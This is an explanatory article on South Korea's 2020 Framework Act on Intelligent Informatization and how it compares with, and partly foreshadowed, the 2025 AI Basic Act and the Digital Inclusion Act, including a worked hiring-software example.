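In its roadmap of 24 December 2020, the government called the 2020 Act the basic law for the age of AI but acknowledged gaps in AI-specific law. Forty academics and lawyers had held 29 meetings that year to identify them. The roadmap covered issues ranging from copyright in training data to whether courts could punish an AI system for a crime. Officials planned a data framework act and a digital inclusion act, and considered changes to the civil, criminal, copyright and privacy laws, but they did not plan a general AI law.

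Only one task, the oversight of algorithms, involved a possible amendment to the 2020 Act, and then only from 2023, if self-regulation fell short.

### A safety rule held in reserve

The Act already contained one rule that could have bound AI companies, in Article 21 on technical standards. The article's second paragraph, which the roadmap quotes, requires businesses whose intelligent information technology closely affects people's lives or physical safety to develop, manage and use it according to standards that the science minister issues. The enforcement decree determines which technologies this covers.

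In December 2020 the government was withholding these standards because it considered the technology and the market too immature. It suggested they might require an emergency stop and access logs. If it had met its target of late 2022, South Korea would have had binding safety rules for some AI systems about a year and a half before the EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. In 2024 Kim Yun-myung remarked that South Korea had no law governing AI, which suggests the standards either never appeared or made little difference.

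### Four years of bills

Lawmakers began work on a separate AI law before the 2020 Act took effect. According to a ministry statement reported by 박, a lawmaker first introduced an AI bill in July 2020, a month after the Act was promulgated. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* dates the first comprehensive bill to 2021, so the earlier one may have been narrower. On either date, the sponsors had seen little or nothing of how the Act worked in practice.

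In 2021 the European Commission proposed its AI Act, and the ministry asked experts for advice. Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, opposed copying it. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, Park (2026) recalls warning that a single set of rules for every industry would impose the wrong requirements on some uses and conflict with existing rules for particular sectors. The ministry chose a milder version of the European approach anyway.

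The ministry also tried to write the motto of the 2019 strategy, "allow first and regulate later", into the bill. Civic groups objected in March 2023, and that August the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting the clause and adding a human rights impact assessment. According to Park, the dispute held up the bill in the 21st National Assembly, whose term ended in 2024. The next Assembly removed the clause.

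The new Assembly also had many new bills to consider. Shin & Kim list nineteen that went into the final text: five from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two with sponsors from both sides. The Future of Privacy Forum counts twenty. A subcommittee combined them in November 2024, and the Assembly passed the combined bill on 26 December. Choi (2025) notes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that it had overwhelming support from both sides despite the turmoil over President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law and his impeachment. The government promulgated the AI Basic Act on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

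The Assembly had already passed an amendment on 30 December 2025, and the government promulgated it two days before the main law took effect. Part of the amendment applied at once and the rest from 21 July 2026, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

Most of the amendment promotes AI. Digital Today reports that public bodies must give AI products priority consideration when they buy goods and services. Officials who buy or use such products no longer have to compensate their institution for losses, unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The amendment also provides for a startup fund and financial help for people who cannot afford AI services.

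### Why lawmakers wrote a separate law

Amending the 2020 Act would have had some advantages. The same ministry administered it, Article 21 already allowed for safety standards, and a single statute would have avoided the overlap that had troubled officials since the 1990s.

Park thinks the ministry wanted more authority over a technology that several ministries were competing to regulate. In Park's view, it also wanted to legislate quickly, partly because the Korean public and media tend to blame the government when an accident happens and no law provides for punishment. Park is not a neutral source, having opposed the ministry's approach from the start and later worked with the presidential AI committee. The account explains well why the ministry wanted one law for all industries, but less well why that law had to be new, since the ministry could have expanded its authority by amending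 the 2020 Act.

The old law's definitions were probably a bigger obstacle. "Intelligent information technology" covers so much that an amendment imposing duties on AI companies would have needed its own definitions, list of risky uses and class of regulated businesses, which would have made it effectively a separate law.

There were also political reasons to write a new statute. Park writes that members of the responsible committee wanted to be early movers by enacting the first AI law, and revising an informatization statute would have brought them much less credit. A new bill also let the ministry offer something to each side: subsidies for industry, and the legal duties that civic groups and progressive lawmakers demanded. Ministry officials have informally implied that they mainly wanted a legal basis for promoting AI, and that they accepted the duties to get political support.

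In 2025, Sung-su Shin argued for revising the 2020 Act, based partly on concerns about biased algorithms, misuse of personal data, transparency and the digital divide. Separate statutes now address each of these issues at least in part. The strongest remaining argument for revising the Act is the need to decide which of its articles the newer laws have made redundant.

### The two laws compared

The table relies on Shin & Kim's and the Future of Privacy Forum's summaries of the AI Basic Act. Numbers in parentheses are article numbers.

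| Subject | 2020 Act | AI Basic Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition of AI | Part of "intelligent information technology", together with related technologies | Electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning and judgment; separate definitions of AI systems, high-impact AI and generative AI |
| Who has duties | Mainly public bodies; firms with safety-critical technology, if the minister issues standards (21) | "AI business operators", Korean or foreign, that develop AI or offer products and services using it |
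| Planning | Comprehensive plan (6), approved by the ICT Strategy Committee | AI master plan every three years (6), approved by a committee chaired by the president (7) |
| Ethics | General article on ethics (62) | Government ethics principles (27); ethics committees in private organizations (28) |
| Impact assessment | Government assessment of effects on society (56) | Operators must try to assess the effects of high-impact AI on basic rights (35) |
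| Safety duties | Technical standards (21); protective measures (60) | Risk management for the largest AI systems (32); risk plans, explanations, human oversight and records for high-impact AI (34) |
| Penalties | Administrative fines (70) | Administrative fines of up to 30 million won, or about $21,000 (43) |

The narrower definition hasn't ended arguments about scope. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report by ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favors light regulation, objects that many ordinary programs make predictions or recommendations, so the term "AI system" could cover a statistical model in a spreadsheet. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but in practice the strictest duties apply only to high-impact AI, which must also belong to a listed area. They would not apply to a sales forecast in a spreadsheet.

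The difference in planning is greater than the table shows. When the president's committee recommends changing a law or system, the responsible agency must draw up a plan for the change. ITIF considers this too much power for a body with little specialist knowledge of medicine or finance.

### A hiring program under both laws

Suppose a supermarket chain receives two thousand applications for forty jobs and buys a program to rank them. The program learned from the chain's past hiring decisions, and it marks down applicants with long gaps in their work history. Many of these applicants are women who stopped working to raise children.

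Under the 2020 Act, the program counts as intelligent information technology. The government could include hiring software in a social impact assessment, and the general article on ethics is relevant. But Article 21 would not apply even if the minister had issued standards, because ranking job applications doesn't endanger anyone's life or physical safety. None of these provisions would require the chain or the software company to explain the decision to a rejected applicant.

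The AI Basic Act's list of high-impact areas includes judgments with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan assessments" (CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). The software company must therefore check in advance whether its program is high-impact, and can ask the ministry to confirm. If it is, the company needs a risk management plan, a way to explain results and the main criteria behind them, measures to protect users, human supervision and written records. It must also try to assess the program's effect on basic rights. Public bodies are to favor products that have had this assessment, but this gives little incentive to a company that sells to supermarkets.

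These duties may still do little for the applicant. The law distinguishes a "user", who receives an AI product or service, from an "affected person", whose life, safety or basic rights the product or service significantly affects. Here the chain is the user and the applicant is the affected person. According to Park, the ministry used its decree and guidelines to treat organizations that deploy AI, such as the chain, as users in need of protection, and removed them from the group that has duties. Yet the chain decides how much weight to give the ranking and whether a manager looks at the rejected applications. On this reading, even the duty to tell users about AI does little here, because the software company has to inform the chain, which already knows it is using AI.

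Park calls the ministry's interpretation aggressive, though it has some basis in the text. The law's second type of operator is a business that offers products or services using AI, and a supermarket sorting its own applications does not offer such products or services.

Enforcement is also mild. If the software company provided no human supervision, the ministry could investigate and order it to correct this. According to Shin & Kim's list of violations, the company would be fined only if it ignored the order.

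The job applicant's best protection is still the Personal Information Protection Act. Yang Seung-yeop's *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025) cites Article 37-2 of that act as the source of people's rights to consent and to information where AI is concerned. The 2026 draft decree for the amended AI Basic Act does mention job seekers, but as one of the groups that may have difficulty accessing expensive AI services.

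### How far the 2020 Act was a precursor

The AI Basic Act's definition of an "AI society" almost certainly comes from the 2020 Act. ITIF summarizes it as a society that creates value and drives progress through AI in industry, the economy, society, culture and administration. The 2020 Act's definition of an "intelligent information society" names the same five fields. The drafters seem to have kept the old sentence and changed the technology it named, as the 2020 Act's drafters had done before them.

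The promotion chapters also have a lot in common. The article titles listed by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) mention training data, small firms, specialist staff, clusters and data centers, all of which have close counterparts in the 2020 Act. This is weaker evidence, since almost any law to promote a technology industry would cover these subjects. The titles also cannot show where the newer law cites the older one.

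Park traces responsibility for AI policy to the part of the science ministry that succeeded the Ministry of Information and Communication, which ran informatization policy in the 1990s. Park thinks this telecommunications background helps explain why the AI Basic Act came to resemble the regulation of network operators, which distinguishes between providers and the users to be protected.

The main duties on companies have other origins. Park identifies the EU AI Act as the general model and a Canadian bill as an important influence, including for the term "high-impact AI". The Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025, so the term never took effect in Canada. South Korean lawmakers left out the EU's list of banned uses and its four levels of risk. The requirement for large foreign companies to appoint a domestic representative had a precedent in Korean privacy law.

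Article 21 of the 2020 Act complicates this account. It already combined a category of dangerous technology with binding standards for the businesses involved, and it may have influenced the later law. But the roadmap mentions the European Commission's February 2020 plan to regulate high-risk AI, so Korean officials knew of the European model before they had used Article 21.

The 2020 Act's planning and promotion provisions can therefore be called a precursor to the AI Basic Act, but the term poorly describes the 2020 Act's role in regulating companies. The 2020 Act as a whole is not a predecessor, because the AI Basic Act did not replace it.

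### What is still in force

The 2020 Act has lost more of its role in addressing the digital divide than in governing AI. In December 2020 the government already considered the Act too vague on digital inclusion and planned a separate law for late 2021, but that law passed three years later than planned. Asia Business Daily's *Kiosk Usage Becomes More Convenient* reports that the Assembly passed the Digital Inclusion Act on 26 December 2024, the same day as the AI Basic Act. Both laws took effect on the same day in January 2026. According to MLex's *South Korea set to enforce law to promote inclusive use of AI* (2026), policies aimed only at closing the digital divide had come to seem insufficient to prevent social and economic discrimination.

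According to Digital Today, the new law combines three bills with rules from the 2020 Act, including those on digital skills education and certifying accessible products. If accessibility certification has moved entirely to the new law, the 2020 Act has lost its most detailed scheme and much of its power to impose penalties.

The Digital Inclusion Act built on the 2020 Act's rules for self-service kiosks. On 27 March 2025, amendments to the 2020 Act and its decree required businesses that install or operate kiosks to take measures to make them accessible and easy to use. But most restaurants and cafes buy or lease standard machines, so they can't do much about a screen that a wheelchair user cannot reach. The Digital Inclusion Act extended the duties to manufacturers, which must build machines that support these measures, and to leasing companies, which may not refuse to supply them without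 good reason. Large and mid-sized firms had three months without orders or fines, other medium-sized and small companies had until July 2026, and the smallest businesses have until January 2027. The one-year guidance period under the 2025 amendments continued until 27 March 2026, despite the change of law.

The Digital Inclusion Act added another impact assessment. Public bodies must check for discrimination and gaps in access when they introduce new "intelligent information services", a term from the 2020 Act. The science minister can separately assess policies closely related to inclusion. These assessments and those under the AI Basic Act reduce the need for assessments under Article 56.

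The government still uses other parts of the 2020 Act. It adopted its latest comprehensive plan under the Act in March 2026, two months after the AI Basic Act took effect. The AI Basic Act has no articles on public networks, cable conduits or overdependence on digital services, so it gives the government no reason to repeal the parts of the 2020 Act that cover them.

Recent proposals on AI rules have focused on the AI Basic Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act* (2026) records a bill of 26 June on the use of non-personal data to train AI. Digital Policy Alert also lists a bill of 27 July that would change the disclosure duties for generative AI. The Korea AI Action Plan also instructs the ministry to revise the AI Basic Act, and Park hopes the revision will finally separate the duties of AI developers from those of businesses that use AI.
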